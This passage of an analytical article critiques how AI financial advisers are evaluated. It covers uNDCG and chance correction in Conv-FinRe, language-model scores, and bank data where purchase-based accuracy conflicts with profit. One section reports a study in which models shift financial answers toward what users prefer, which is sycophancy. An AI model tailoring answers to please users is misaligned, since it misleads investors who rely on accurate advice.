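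Yet Wang and colleagues report an average of 0.73 for 1,000 random orderings of each list. They must have changed the utilities or the formula in a way the paper doesn't describe, probably to avoid negative gains. The 0.73 average isn't enough to identify the change. If ten utilities are spaced like typical draws from a bell curve, a random ranking averages about 0.82 when all the utilities are shifted up so that the lowest is 0, and about 0.62 when the negative ones are replaced with 0. Either method could produce 0.73 with a more lopsided set of utilities, and other methods could too.

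This omission affects how the scores should be interpreted. If a random ranking scores 0.73, a uNDCG of 0.87 is only about halfway from random to perfect, whereas under the printed formula it would be most of the way. Other researchers who follow the printed formula also can't expect to reproduce the published scores.

### Correcting for chance

A chance-corrected score gives a random ranking 0 and a perfect ranking 1:

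(score − average score of a random ranking) ÷ (perfect score − average score of a random ranking)

Feng and Karmaker (2023), in *Joint upper & expected value normalization for evaluation of retrieval systems*, apply this correction to NDCG because even a random ordering scores well when most of the candidates are good, so a high score doesn't show that the system has learned anything. Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Topic Difficulty Using Normalized Discounted Cumulated Gain*, had used a similar baseline to judge how hard a search topic was, by counting how many systems beat a random ranking.

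With the shifted utilities, a random ranking of the four stocks has an expected DCG of 3.46. The momentum ranking's corrected score is therefore (3.80 − 3.46) ÷ (4.06 − 3.46), which is 0.57. With the original utilities the random total is 0, and the corrected score is 0.34 ÷ 0.60, again 0.57. This is how the rankings compare on each measure when the investor has bought A:

| Measure | Utility ranking | Momentum ranking | Random average |
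|---|---|---|---|
| uNDCG, original utilities | 1 | 0.57 | 0 |
| uNDCG, lowest utility raised to 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| uNDCG, chance-corrected | 1 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau with the utility ranking | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.5 | 1 | 0.52 |
| HR@1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| HR@3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Feng and Karmaker use a different formula for rankings that do worse than chance. They divide the shortfall by the random score, so that a list with no relevant results gets −1. This works for search results, but it would mean dividing by zero for Conv-FinRe's original utilities, whose random score is 0. The simpler formula avoids this problem, although it has no fixed minimum.

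Feng and Karmaker tested how much the correction matters in practice by comparing eight ranking methods on 10,000 Bing search queries. They compared each pair of methods at five list lengths, making 140 comparisons. Over all the queries, correcting the scores never changed whether a difference between two methods was statistically significant. It did change this in 46 of the 140 comparisons on the 1,000 queries where the methods did little better than chance, but in none on the 1,000 queries where they beat chance by the most.

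The correction may therefore leave the order of the models in Conv-FinRe unchanged if they all rank far better than chance. There, it is mainly useful for showing how large the differences between models are. With the published baselines, a random ranking scores 0.27 below a perfect one on uNDCG and 0.71 below on MRR, so a difference of 0.05 in uNDCG covers about the same share of the range as a difference of 0.13 in MRR.

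Hoyt and colleagues made the corresponding corrections to MRR and hit rate and showed that they can reverse a conclusion. They tested four programs on databases that ranged from 14 entries to about 40,000. By ordinary MRR, one program, TuckER, did better on the smallest database than on the largest, because finding the right answer among 14 options is much easier. After the correction, it did better on the largest. Every list in Conv-FinRe has ten stocks, so correcting MRR cannot change the order of its models, but the correction would be essential for comparing them with models tested on longer lists.

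### Averages and upper limits

For a single list, every version of uNDCG that subtracts a constant and divides by a positive one ranks advisers in the same order. The versions can disagree once scores are averaged over many lists. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (2023) shows this for recommender systems. Suppose the best attainable DCG is 4 in one week and 1 in the next. One adviser obtains 3.6 and 0.6, and another obtains 3.2 and 0.8. The first adviser has the higher total, 4.2 against 4.0. But when each week's DCG is divided by the best attainable, the first adviser scores 0.9 and 0.6, an average of 0.75, while the second scores 0.8 in both weeks and ranks higher.

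Dividing by the best attainable total weights every week equally, even when the order hardly matters to the investor. Chance correction has the same effect because it also divides by a quantity that differs between lists. Averaging the undivided totals would give more weight to weeks when the investor had more to gain. But in Conv-FinRe, those totals would not show how much the investor had to gain, because of the standardisation.

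Even after chance correction, a score of 1 is harder to reach against the investor's purchases than against the utility ranking. An adviser that knew an investor's penalties could calculate the utility ranking and score 1 on uNDCG every time. It could not predict every purchase, because the multinomial logit assumes that purchases are partly random. In the four-stock example, the investor buys B, the stock with the highest utility, only 47 percent of the time. An adviser that always gave the utility ranking would therefore have an expected HR@1 of 0.47 and an expected reciprocal rank of 0.69, or 0.35 after correction for chance. If the model of the investor is right, no adviser could do better on average without knowing something about the purchases beyond the utilities.

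## What seven language models did when marked both ways

Wang and colleagues gave seven language models the same 230 ranking tasks, one for each purchase in the ten investors' records. All seven scored well above chance against both references, but a different model scored highest on each. Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model from Meta, came closest to the investors' utility rankings. XuanYuan3-70B, which the Chinese company Du Xiaoman trained further on financial texts, most often put the purchased stock first. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is a persistent tension between giving rational advice and matching what people do. Their results support this only weakly, partly because of how they built the tasks.

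### From purchases to conversations

Wang and colleagues generated a conversation around each participant's trading record afterwards; the participants never spoke to an adviser. Each conversation opens with a four-turn interview that restates the participant's questionnaire answers in everyday language, matched to the financial knowledge they had reported. Each trading step then adds one turn, in which the three simulated advisers recommend stocks using the utility, momentum and risk-sensitivity rankings. The simulated investor buys what the participant actually bought and gives a reason that the researchers generated to fit the purchase.

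At each step, a language model reads the conversation so far and a summary of the past week's prices, returns and volatility, then ranks the ten stocks. The conversation grows from the interview alone in the first task to 26 turns in the last, which can exceed 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Wang and colleagues give the model the role of a personal investment adviser but deliberately leave its objective unstated. The model has to infer whether to rank the stocks by how well they serve the investor or by how likely the investor is to buy them next.

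Three experts in finance and conversational systems checked whether the conversations were believable. They read one from each participant and rated it from 0 to 9 for consistent roles, natural language, plausible behaviour by the investor and coherence between turns. The average was 8.1. The experts had no real advisory conversations to compare them with, so it is hard to know what a real one would have scored.

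A believable conversation can also misrepresent the participant. Suppose the momentum adviser recommends Tesla and the scripted investor buys it, saying the recent gains look strong. A model could reasonably infer that this person listens to the momentum adviser. But the participant heard no recommendation and may have bought Tesla because they like the cars. The models must infer what the investor wants partly from invented reasons that no participant confirmed.

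### The scores

Llama-3.3-70B, XuanYuan3-70B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B date from 2024. The other three models, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, date from 2025. The table gives chance-corrected scores in brackets, and its last three columns give Kendall's tau between the model's list and each adviser's ranking.

| Model | uNDCG | MRR | HR@1 | HR@3 | Tau, utility | Tau, momentum | Tau, risk |
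|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.97 (0.89) | 0.52 (0.32) | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 (0.78) | 0.56 (0.38) | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 (0.78) | 0.46 (0.24) | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.94 (0.78) | 0.47 (0.25) | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.92 (0.70) | 0.63 (0.48) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
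| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.92 (0.70) | 0.51 (0.31) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 0.92 (0.70) | 0.65 (0.51) | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Random | 0.73 (0) | 0.29 (0) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The uncorrected uNDCG scores are all close to 1, which makes the models look almost equally good. The corrected scores are further apart. Llama's is 89 percent of the way from a random ranking to a perfect one, while the lowest three are about 70 percent of the way. The published scores are given to only two decimal places, so each corrected uNDCG could be off by about 0.02.

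The models differ more in choice recovery, meaning how high they rank the stock the investor bought. XuanYuan3 put the purchased stock first in about 124 of the 230 tasks, Llama in 83 and GPT-5.2 in 67. For most models, the published margin of error on this share (HR@1) is 0.03, which is what the usual formula gives for 230 independent cases. By that margin, XuanYuan3's lead over GPT-5.2 is far too large to be luck, but its lead of nine tasks over Qwen2.5 could be.

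The cases are not independent, so the real margins are probably wider. Each investor contributes 23 cases, and one person's strong attachment to a company could noticeably raise or lower a model's score. All ten investors also faced the same market, so a model whose lists happened to suit the late summer of 2025 would have done well for all of them. The seven-day windows behind the utility rankings overlap heavily, and 30 trading days have room for only about four separate ones.

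Wang and colleagues also limited each answer to 126 tokens, which is enough to list ten stock symbols but not to work through the figures first. Many newer models rely on such working for difficult problems, so the limit, though the same for every model, may have held back GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 more than the older models.

### What a high utility score requires

Every model's tau with the utility ranking differs from its tau with the momentum ranking by at most 0.03. Wang and colleagues don't report how similar the two reference rankings are, but Llama's scores set a minimum for that similarity.

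Llama's list has a tau of 0.74 with the utility ranking, which means it reverses 13 percent of the stock pairs, and a tau of 0.73 with the momentum ranking, which means it reverses 13.5 percent. Whenever the two rankings order a pair differently, Llama's list must disagree with one of them. The two rankings can therefore disagree on at most 26.5 percent of pairs, so their tau with each other is at least 0.47.

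A program that sorted the stocks by last week's return, with no information about the investor, would therefore have a tau of at least 0.47 with the utility ranking. XuanYuan3, which had the whole conversation, also got 0.47, and DeepSeek and Qwen2.5 did only slightly better, at 0.51 and 0.52. The program's tau may well be higher than 0.47, in which case it would beat several of the language models.

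The same reasoning limits how closely the utility and risk-sensitivity rankings can agree. Llama's tau is 0.74 with the utility ranking and 0.17 with the risk ranking, so the tau between the two rankings can't exceed 0.43. The utility ranking is therefore closer to recent returns than to the investor's fitted aversion to risk. Wang and colleagues criticise Llama for failing to separate protection against losses from the pursuit of growth. But even a model that reproduced the utility ranking perfectly would have a tau of at most 0.43 with the risk ranking, so a modest risk score is partly a consequence of a good utility score.

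The paper describes DeepSeek as the most balanced model, with slightly more consistent attention to safety than the GPT models, but the table doesn't support this. GPT-5.2 has a higher tau than DeepSeek with all three rankings, including risk (0.28 against 0.26). Qwen3 equals DeepSeek on risk and has a higher tau with the other two rankings. The differences on risk are within the margin of error, so there is little reason to rank these three models on it.

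The experiment's only baseline is a random ranking. A high uNDCG means that a model did better than shuffling the stocks, which is a very low standard when the prompt includes the week's returns. Scoring the momentum ranking the same way would have shown how much the models gained from knowing anything about the investor. Wang and colleagues have released the data and code, so other researchers could calculate the momentum score without running a language model.

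### Advice that contains the answer

The models may also have earned some of their utility scores by copying, because one of the simulated advisers recommends stocks according to the utility ranking. Copying would be easiest if the prompt included the advisers' current recommendations, but Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about whether it did. In their account of the task, a model receives the advisers' recommendations at each step before producing its own list, while their formal definition of the input includes only recommendations from earlier steps. With only those, a model could not simply repeat the utility adviser's current answer. It would have to infer the adviser's rule from examples, which is harder but still different from inferring what the investor wants.

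No model reproduced a complete utility ranking every time, since that would have given a tau of 1. But the paper doesn't state whether each adviser gives a full list or only a few names. If a model copied a few names and ordered the rest itself, the copied names would determine the top of the list, where uNDCG puts the most weight. That would produce a very high uNDCG and a lower tau, as in Llama's scores.

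A model could score well without favouring any adviser. The utility and momentum advisers use similar rankings, so a model that took a majority vote of all three would usually side with those two against the risk adviser. Its list would look like the result of rational analysis even though the model had only counted votes.

General ability doesn't explain Llama's lead. In *ContractBench* (2026), an unrelated test of AI agents, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 75 percent of attempts, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B in 23 percent each, and Llama-3.3-70B in 7 percent. A model that is weak at long, complicated tasks can still be good at ranking stocks, but it could also come first by sorting them by recent return or following a recommendation, both of which are easy.

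A fairly easy experiment would help show whether a model had inferred the investor's preferences or copied the adviser. The researchers could have the utility adviser recommend stocks according to a different investor's penalties and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged. If a model had inferred the original investor's preferences, its rankings would still reflect them at least partly, while a copying model's rankings would follow the new recommendations. The two investors' penalties would need to differ enough to produce clearly different rankings, which might be difficult with only ten participants.

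### The evidence for a trade-off

In any single task, some conflict between the two standards is unavoidable when the investor buys a stock other than the one with the highest utility, because only one stock can be ranked first. In the four-stock example, moving the purchased stock A above B raises the reciprocal rank from 0.5 to 1 but lowers uNDCG by 0.28. An adviser that already had the best possible score on one measure could therefore improve on the other only by scoring lower on the first.

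The seven models are not obviously at that limit. Llama beats GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 on uNDCG and on all three measures of choice recovery. XuanYuan3 and DeepSeek have the same uNDCG to two decimal places, but XuanYuan3 ranked the purchased stock first about 39 more times. Neither comparison looks like a trade-off between utility and choice recovery.

Across the seven models, the correlation between uNDCG and MRR, calculated from the rounded scores, is about −0.5. This fits the claim that models which do better on utility recover fewer purchases, but seven models are too few to establish a trend, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to +0.4. The negative correlation also depends on XuanYuan3 and Qwen2.5. Without them, the correlation is slightly positive, at about 0.1.

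Wang and colleagues don't report how well the utility ranking itself recovers the purchases, which would be more informative about the trade-off than the correlation is. If investors usually bought a stock near the top of their utility ranking, an adviser could score highly on both measures, and the models' failure to do so would be a weakness in the models. If investors often bought stocks from the bottom half, the references themselves would conflict, and no adviser could avoid the trade-off.

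The unstated objective may also have contributed. One model may give advice while another predicts what the investor will do next, and their lists will then differ even if both models understand the investor equally well. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by running each model twice, instructing it first to rank by suitability and then to predict the purchase. If a model's two scores moved in opposite directions when its instructions changed, the difference between Llama and XuanYuan3 might be due to how each interprets an ambiguous request.

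### The finance-trained model

Wang and colleagues suggest that XuanYuan3's financial training gave it empathy with real investors, and compare it to "a seasoned human consultant". They conclude that domain-specific models tend to overfit investors' passing behaviour, meaning that the models treat chance features of a few purchases as lasting preferences. The experiment includes only one such model, so it can't support a claim about domain-specific models in general.

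Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model, has the same uNDCG and HR@3 as XuanYuan3, and its MRR is only 0.02 lower, so financial training is not necessary to produce this pattern. To test whether it contributes, the researchers would need to compare XuanYuan3 with the version of Llama 3 from which Du Xiaoman built it. Llama-3.3 is a later model with different training, so the large gap between it and XuanYuan3 could have causes other than financial training.

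XuanYuan3 also has the lowest tau with all three advisers' rankings. A model could get these scores by putting the investor's usual stock first and ranking the other nine in an order that only loosely matches the advisers'. That would be useful for predicting purchases, but it falls well short of the judgement of an experienced consultant.

### With and without the conversation

Wang and colleagues also compared each model's uNDCG with and without the conversation history, and sorted the models into three types. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3, which the researchers call adaptive advisors, scored higher with the history. Scores changed little for GPT-4o and Llama, the transaction-driven analysts, which seem to rely more on current market data than on information about the investor. Qwen2.5 and XuanYuan3, the behavioural overfitters, scored lower with the history.

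GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek made most of their improvement within the first ten steps. After that, their results fluctuated but improved little. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the models inferred a rough profile of the investor early on and then had trouble with inconsistent purchases. Another explanation is that there was little left to learn, because the benchmark describes each investor with two numbers that never change, and much of the ranking comes from the week's returns, which are already in the prompt.

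The history contains the utility adviser's past recommendations as well as the investor's past purchases, so removing it takes away both. A model that did better with the history might have learned from the purchases that this investor avoids volatile shares, but it might equally have learned from the adviser which kinds of stock to put first, without learning anything about the investor. Running the models with the purchases but without the advisers would separate these explanations and show how well a model can infer preferences when no one in the conversation already knows them.

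The result for the overfitters, Qwen2.5 and XuanYuan3, is harder to dismiss. They moved away from the utility ranking, which is fitted to the investor's purchases, so a model that interpreted those purchases correctly should have moved towards it. They must have responded to something else in the conversation. The names of recently purchased stocks are an obvious candidate, although the invented reasons could also have misled them.

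*The Price of Agreement* (2026) describes a similar effect in other financial tasks. It defines sycophancy in this setting as an AI system's tendency to make mistakes it would not have made without knowledge of the user. Adding information about users and their preferences moved the models' answers substantially away from the reference answers. Performance fell only slightly or moderately when users disputed a correct answer. A departure from the reference is easier to call a mistake in those tasks than in Conv-FinRe, where the reference is an estimate of what the investor wants.

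All three adaptive advisors date from 2025, and the other four models date from 2024. The 2025 models also have the three lowest MRR scores, with GPT-5.2 below GPT-4o and Qwen3 below Qwen2.5. Newer models may be less likely to repeat what an investor did last, or the short limit on answers may have lowered their scores. In either case, the three types may reflect when the models were released more than lasting differences between their makers.

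### Repeating the last purchase

Wang and colleagues report no baseline that simply puts the investor's most recent purchase at the top of every list, although people often return to the same few companies. Suppose an investor bought Tesla at the first twelve steps and Verizon at the last eleven. After the first step, this baseline's top choice would be right 21 times out of 22, without using any information about risk, return or the investor's finances.

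It is unknown whether the ten participants behaved like this, but the answer could change how to interpret XuanYuan3's HR@1 of 0.54, which is more than five times the random score. If repeating the last purchase would have scored 0.3, XuanYuan3 inferred a good deal more about the investors than their latest choice. If it would have scored 0.6, the model did worse than a very simple rule. The same baseline would help interpret the overfitters' results, because models that mostly repeat recent purchases would score higher on choice recovery and lower on uNDCG when they receive the history.

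A later experiment makes this a serious possibility. In *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) followed 80 volunteers who traded with virtual money for three months. Language models had to imitate these investors rather than advise them. The models read each person's past trades, holdings, browsing and market news, then predicted what that person would do on the next trading day.

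On whether the person would trade at all, no model reliably beat a rule that predicted a trade whenever the person had traded the day before. The rule was right on 79.8 percent of days and the best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, on 79.2 percent. Always predicting no trade would have been right on 75.2 percent of days.

He and colleagues then removed one kind of information at a time from the input to another model, GPT-5.6-Luna. Without the recent trades, its accuracy fell by 23 percentage points. Removing any one of the holdings, the browsing, the market news or the investor's long-term profile lowered it by at most 1.4 points, within the margin of error. So for this question, the model relied almost entirely on the investor's recent trades.

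When choosing assets, GPT-5.6-Luna did not merely repeat the most recently bought ones, because removing any one kind of information changed more than half of its lists. He and colleagues report no last-purchase baseline for assets either. Their finding about trading days makes it plausible that recent purchases explain much of the choice recovery in Conv-FinRe, but it can't replace the missing comparison with that baseline.

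### Results on newer models

All seven models are now out of date. GPT-5.2 was recent when the benchmark appeared in February 2026, but by September He and colleagues had tested two versions of the newer GPT-5.6. The Fin AI, the research group that hosts the benchmark, keeps public leaderboards for several of its financial tests, but its October 2026 listing has none for Conv-FinRe. No one seems to have published a rerun on newer models. Gong and colleagues, including two of the Conv-FinRe researchers, have since tested advisers on simulated investors instead.

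The experiment by He and colleagues is the closest available guide to how well newer models would recover investors' choices. Each model could name up to five assets that a person might buy the next day. On days when the person did buy something, the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, named a correct asset 41 percent of the time. GPT-5.6-Sol did so 23 percent of the time, well below the much older GPT-4o-mini at 38 percent, even though it was the most accurate at predicting whether people would trade.

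These figures look poor next to the HR@3 of 0.69 for XuanYuan3 and Qwen2.5, but the tasks are very different. Each Conv-FinRe list contains all ten stocks the investor could have bought, so it always includes the purchase. The volunteers could trade far more widely, and on 27 percent of buying days the model's candidates included none of their purchases. He and colleagues found that the models also missed many assets that were among the candidates.

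They then took three of the volunteers for whom they had good records and compared each real portfolio with a simulated one based on the model's predicted trades. For two people, the final returns differed by less than 2 percentage points. For the third, the real portfolio gained 11 percent while the simulated one lost 8.4 percent, even though the model had predicted that person's trading days moderately well.

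## Whether real investors' purchases point to good investments

The list of five assets that scored 0.87 against a customer's purchases but lost 5.6 percent was only an illustration. Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues used records from a large European bank to test whether real recommendations show the same mismatch. They found that lists matching customers' purchases more closely tended to earn slightly less.

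### The bank's customers and the experiment

The data released in *FAR-Trans* (Sanz-Cruzado, Droukas and McCreadie, 2024) cover 29,090 customers who invested through the bank in Greece between January 2018 and November 2022. They include prices for 806 shares, bonds and funds, of which customers traded only 321. Most customers were small savers, and more than half made three trades or fewer in the five years. Twelve assets accounted for over half of all trades, so their performance can strongly affect any result, despite the large number of customers.

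Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues chose 61 dates, two weeks apart, from August 2019 to November 2021. On each date, 12 algorithms each gave every customer a list of ten assets that the customer had never traded. The researchers scored each list on its nDCG against the customer's purchases over the next six months, and on the ten assets' average return over the same period, converted to a monthly rate.

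One algorithm chose assets at random, three predicted returns from past prices, six learned from customers' purchases, and two combined both approaches. The researchers tuned all of them for profit, including those that learned from purchases, so tuning for the wrong target cannot explain a low return. Two of the three tuning dates fell inside the test period, which may have slightly inflated the returns.

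### Why the scores need not agree

Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues first proved that the definitions of the two scores are not enough to make them agree. If every conceivable customer is paired with every possible list of recommendations, the correlation between any purchase-based score and any profit-based score is exactly zero.

For example, a market might have two assets, X, which will rise over the next six months, and Y, which will fall. An adviser recommends one of them to a customer, who may buy neither asset, only X, only Y, or both. Recommending X matches the customer's purchases in two of these four cases, and so does recommending Y. Knowing that an asset made money therefore doesn't help us predict whether a customer bought it.

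The general proof works the same way. It defines a customer by the assets they have already traded and the assets they will buy next. A purchase-based score depends on how many assets the customer buys and where these appear in the list, but not on which assets they are. A profit-based score depends only on the list. For any two lists, the customers can therefore be matched one to one, so that each customer's purchases on the first list are in the same positions as their match's purchases on the second, and the two lists get the same score. Every list therefore has the same average purchase score, whether its assets gain or lose money.

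This argument is not specific to finance and would apply equally to the films people watch and those films' box-office takings. The theorem gives a customer who will buy every losing asset the same weight as one who will buy every winner. Real customers are not spread evenly over all the possibilities, and only data can show whether they tend to buy winners or losers. In the two-asset market, the correlation would be 1 if everyone bought only X, but −0.13 if 56.5 percent bought only Y and the rest only X.

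### What the algorithms earned

For the bank's customers, the correlation was −0.13. Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues calculated it from about 1.5 million scores, one for each combination of customer, algorithm and date. These are the averages for each algorithm:

| Algorithm | Learns from | nDCG | Return per month | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 0.01 | 0.71% | 0.27 |
| Random forest | Prices | 0.02 | 2.59% | 0.61 |
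| Linear regression | Prices | 0.02 | 2.49% | 0.73 |
| LightGBM | Prices | 0.02 | 2.25% | 0.61 |
| Popularity | Purchases | 0.27 | 0.06% | 0.44 |
| LightGCN | Purchases | 0.34 | 0.04% | 0.50 |
| Association rules | Purchases | 0.26 | 0.07% | 0.51 |
| Matrix factorisation | Purchases | 0.18 | 0.38% | 0.47 |
| Similar buyers | Purchases | 0.16 | 1.19% | 0.43 |
| Similar questionnaires | Purchases, questionnaires | 0.27 | 0.26% | 0.46 |
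| Hybrid aimed at purchases | Both | 0.23 | 0.63% | 0.49 |
| Hybrid aimed at returns | Both | 0.03 | 1.32% | 0.46 |
| Market average | | | 0.79% | 0.29 |

LightGCN, a neural network that learns from who bought what, predicted purchases best, but its recommendations earned the least, about half a percent a year. Five of the six algorithms that learned from purchases did worse than the market. None of them lost money on average, despite the warning in the paper's summary that such algorithms might. Their heavy losses, about 5 percent a month, came from recommendations made between September 2019 and March 2020, which were tested over six-month periods that included the Covid-19 crash.

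The three price-based algorithms earned about three times as much as the market but predicted investors' purchases little better than chance. They too failed at times, notably in the downturn of early 2022, but each still earned more than any given purchase-based algorithm on at least 36 of the 61 dates.

Across the 12 averages in the table, the correlation is about −0.8, much stronger than for individual scores. This is partly due to the choice of algorithms, since three were designed for profit and had no information about the customers. But the pattern also appears among the six that learned from purchases, where the two worst at predicting purchases, matrix factorisation and similar buyers, earned the most.

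The −0.13 figure is less certain than its large sample suggests. Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues report that it differs significantly from zero, but their test treats the 1.5 million scores as independent, even though many customers bought the same dozen assets and the whole period contains only about five non-overlapping six-month windows. The result is good evidence that purchases were a poor guide to profit at this bank in these years, but much weaker evidence that the relationship is generally negative.

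The table also shows that knowing the individual customer did little to help predict purchases. Only two algorithms beat the popularity algorithm, which recommended the most frequently bought assets to everyone. One of the two compared customers by their answers to the bank's risk questionnaire, and it scored 0.272 against 0.271 for popularity. Customers' stated attitudes to risk therefore added almost nothing, although the bank had estimated the risk profiles of about a quarter of customers instead of asking them.

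### Were the customers poor investors?

Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the negative correlation, beginning with the customers' skill. In the six months after each date, customers earned an average of 0.18 percent a month, while the average asset earned 0.43 percent. (The market average in the table above is 0.79 percent, and the researchers do not explain the difference.)

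The median customer did about as well as the median asset, at 0.136 percent against 0.143 percent, and 55 percent of customers made money while only 46 percent of assets rose. The gap between the averages probably comes from a few assets that rose sharply and that few customers held.

Customers' returns also swung more widely than the market's. Around the Covid crash they lost up to 6 percent a month, while the market lost at most 3 percent. In the recovery they gained up to 6 percent a month, while the market gained at most 3 percent. People who hold riskier assets than average would show this pattern whatever their skill. But risk can't be the whole explanation, because customers fell behind while the market was still rising in early 2021 and regained some ground when it turned down that August.

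To check that skill could change the correlation, the researchers invented customers with perfect foresight. They bought at random times and chose from the 50 assets that would rise most over the next six months. With these customers in place of the real ones, the correlation rose to +0.13 and was positive on 59 of the 61 dates.

Even for simulated customers with perfect foresight, the correlation was weak, partly because the algorithms could hardly predict what these customers would buy. The algorithms' nDCG scores stayed below about 0.1, presumably because the winning assets changed from month to month. The tendency to buy losing assets may therefore be stronger than one would infer from a correlation of −0.13. The simulation shows that skill can change the sign of the correlation, but not that a lack of skill caused the negative one.

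### Market events and holding periods

The correlation varied over time, from −0.65 on some dates to about 0.4 on others. Whether customers beat the market predicted its sign on about 85 percent of dates, while whether the market rose or fell predicted it on only about half, no better than chance.

Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues conclude that customers' changing ability to beat the market is the stronger influence. This nearly restates the result, because if the assets customers buy do better than the rest, for whatever reason, lists containing them will usually do better too.

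The third explanation was that customers meant to hold their investments for longer than six months. About 80 percent of customers held their investments for more than a year on average, and the most common holding time was 15 to 18 months. The true times are probably longer, because the researchers had to assume that customers bought their existing holdings on the first day of the data and sold any remaining holdings on the last.

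The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with periods of 1, 3, 9 and 12 months. The overall correlation was negative for every period, between −0.13 and −0.05, but on individual dates it could vary greatly with the period. On the second date, it was about 0.2 after one month and below −0.5 after nine or twelve. The data end too soon to test periods longer than a year, so the experiment cannot show how most of these investments turned out by the time their owners would normally have sold them.

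A further problem is that the experiment counts a purchase made at any time in the six months after the recommendation, but always measures the return from the date of the recommendation. Suppose a share costs 100 in January, falls to 60 in March and rises to 80 by July. A customer who buys in March has gained 33 percent by July, yet the experiment credits a list that recommended the share in January with predicting the purchase and records a loss of 20 percent.

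This may have mattered a lot during the pandemic. Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues found that the bank's customers traded more in March 2020 than in any other month, probably because prices fell. Customers who bought shares cheaply after the crash would have made the correlation more negative, even if they made money. Measuring each return from the day of purchase would show how much of the effect remains.

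### What a profit score leaves out

The price-based algorithms did not necessarily give better advice, because profit over a fixed period does not measure utility. Their recommendations were more than twice as volatile as the market. The random forest's recommendations returned 3.3 times as much as the market, but only about 1.6 times as much per unit of volatility. The similar-buyers algorithm, the only purchase-based one to beat the market, had about 1.5 times the market's return and volatility, so its return per unit of volatility was about the same as the market's. These volatility figures are averages for individual assets and ignore how much the assets would offset one another in a portfolio.

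A list also gets the same profit score whether the customer is saving for a games console or a house, and whether or not they could bear a large loss. The bank classed some customers as conservative, meaning their portfolios should carry extremely low risk. The random forest would have recommended the same volatile list to them as to everyone else, and that list's profit score would have been among the highest available.

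The returns in the experiment also exclude share dividends and bond interest, so they understate what customers earned from the safer assets that many may have wanted for income.

Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues advise researchers to report profit alongside purchase-based scores, and to show how both change over time. Some researchers have combined the two in a single target.

### Training a language model on profitable purchases

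Spadea and Seneviratne (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Investor and Market Behavior for Financial Recommendations*, trained language models on the same bank's records. Their system, FLARKO, can give a model the customer's past trades and summaries of each asset's price over successive ten-week periods. The model then names three assets for the customer to buy for the next six months.

Spadea and Seneviratne trained the models with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that needs only examples of good and bad answers. An asset counted as good if the customer bought it within 180 days and its price rose over that time, and as bad if the customer did not buy it or it lost money. The researchers produced 23,784 sample answers, half good and half bad.

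They then tested the models on dates between December 2021 and June 2022, using three scores:

- Pref@3 is the share of cases in which the three recommendations include an asset the customer bought in the next 180 days.
- Prof@3 is the share in which they include an asset that rose in price.
- Comb@3 is the share in which they include an asset that did both.

The models were four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers ran each one with both sets of facts, with either one alone, and with neither. Its Comb@3 scores were:

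| Model size | Neither | Trades only | Prices only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 4 billion | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The best score, 0.37, came from a model that received neither the customer's trades nor any prices, so only the date distinguished one case from another. The highest Pref@3, 0.53, also came from a model without the customer's trades. These models had probably learned which assets the bank's customers bought most often. Recommending those assets can work well when a dozen assets account for half the trades.

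The two larger models did better with the customer's trades than with no information, which may be a sign of personalisation. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Comb@3 rose from 0.22 to 0.36. But each score has a standard error of about 0.06, so even this difference could be due to chance.

Giving the models both trades and prices produced the best results only on Prof@3, and only for the two larger models, which scored 0.64 and 0.59. Spadea and Seneviratne nevertheless conclude that the combination gave the strongest performance. They attribute the smaller models' poor results with the combination to the length of the prompts. All four models were small even for 2025, so current large models may well make better use of a full trading history.

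Some scores also rest on few cases. The standard error of a proportion depends on the number of cases, so readers can work out that number from the published margins of error. The best Comb@3 corresponds to 29 successes in 78 cases. Other scores rest on between 37 and about 200 cases, and the researchers do not explain why the number varies. If they left out cases in which a model gave no usable answer, they were comparing the models on different sets of customers.

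Spadea and Seneviratne also compared their best results with eight of the older algorithms and a random baseline. FLARKO beat all of them on Pref@3 and Comb@3, but most of the older algorithms beat it on Prof@3. In the original experiment, the algorithms could recommend only assets that were new to the customer. FLARKO's published description includes no such rule. If the older algorithms kept the restriction, the language models had an advantage, because they could also score by naming assets that the customer already owned and bought again.

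### Selecting the facts first

A follow-up paper, *Parallel and Multi-Stage Knowledge Graph Retrieval for Behaviorally Aligned Financial Asset Recommendations* (Spadea and Seneviratne, 2025), introduces RAG-FLARKO, a new version intended to solve the problem of long prompts. A language model first picks out the customer's most relevant trades, then uses them to choose which price summaries to read. Only the selected facts go into the final prompt.

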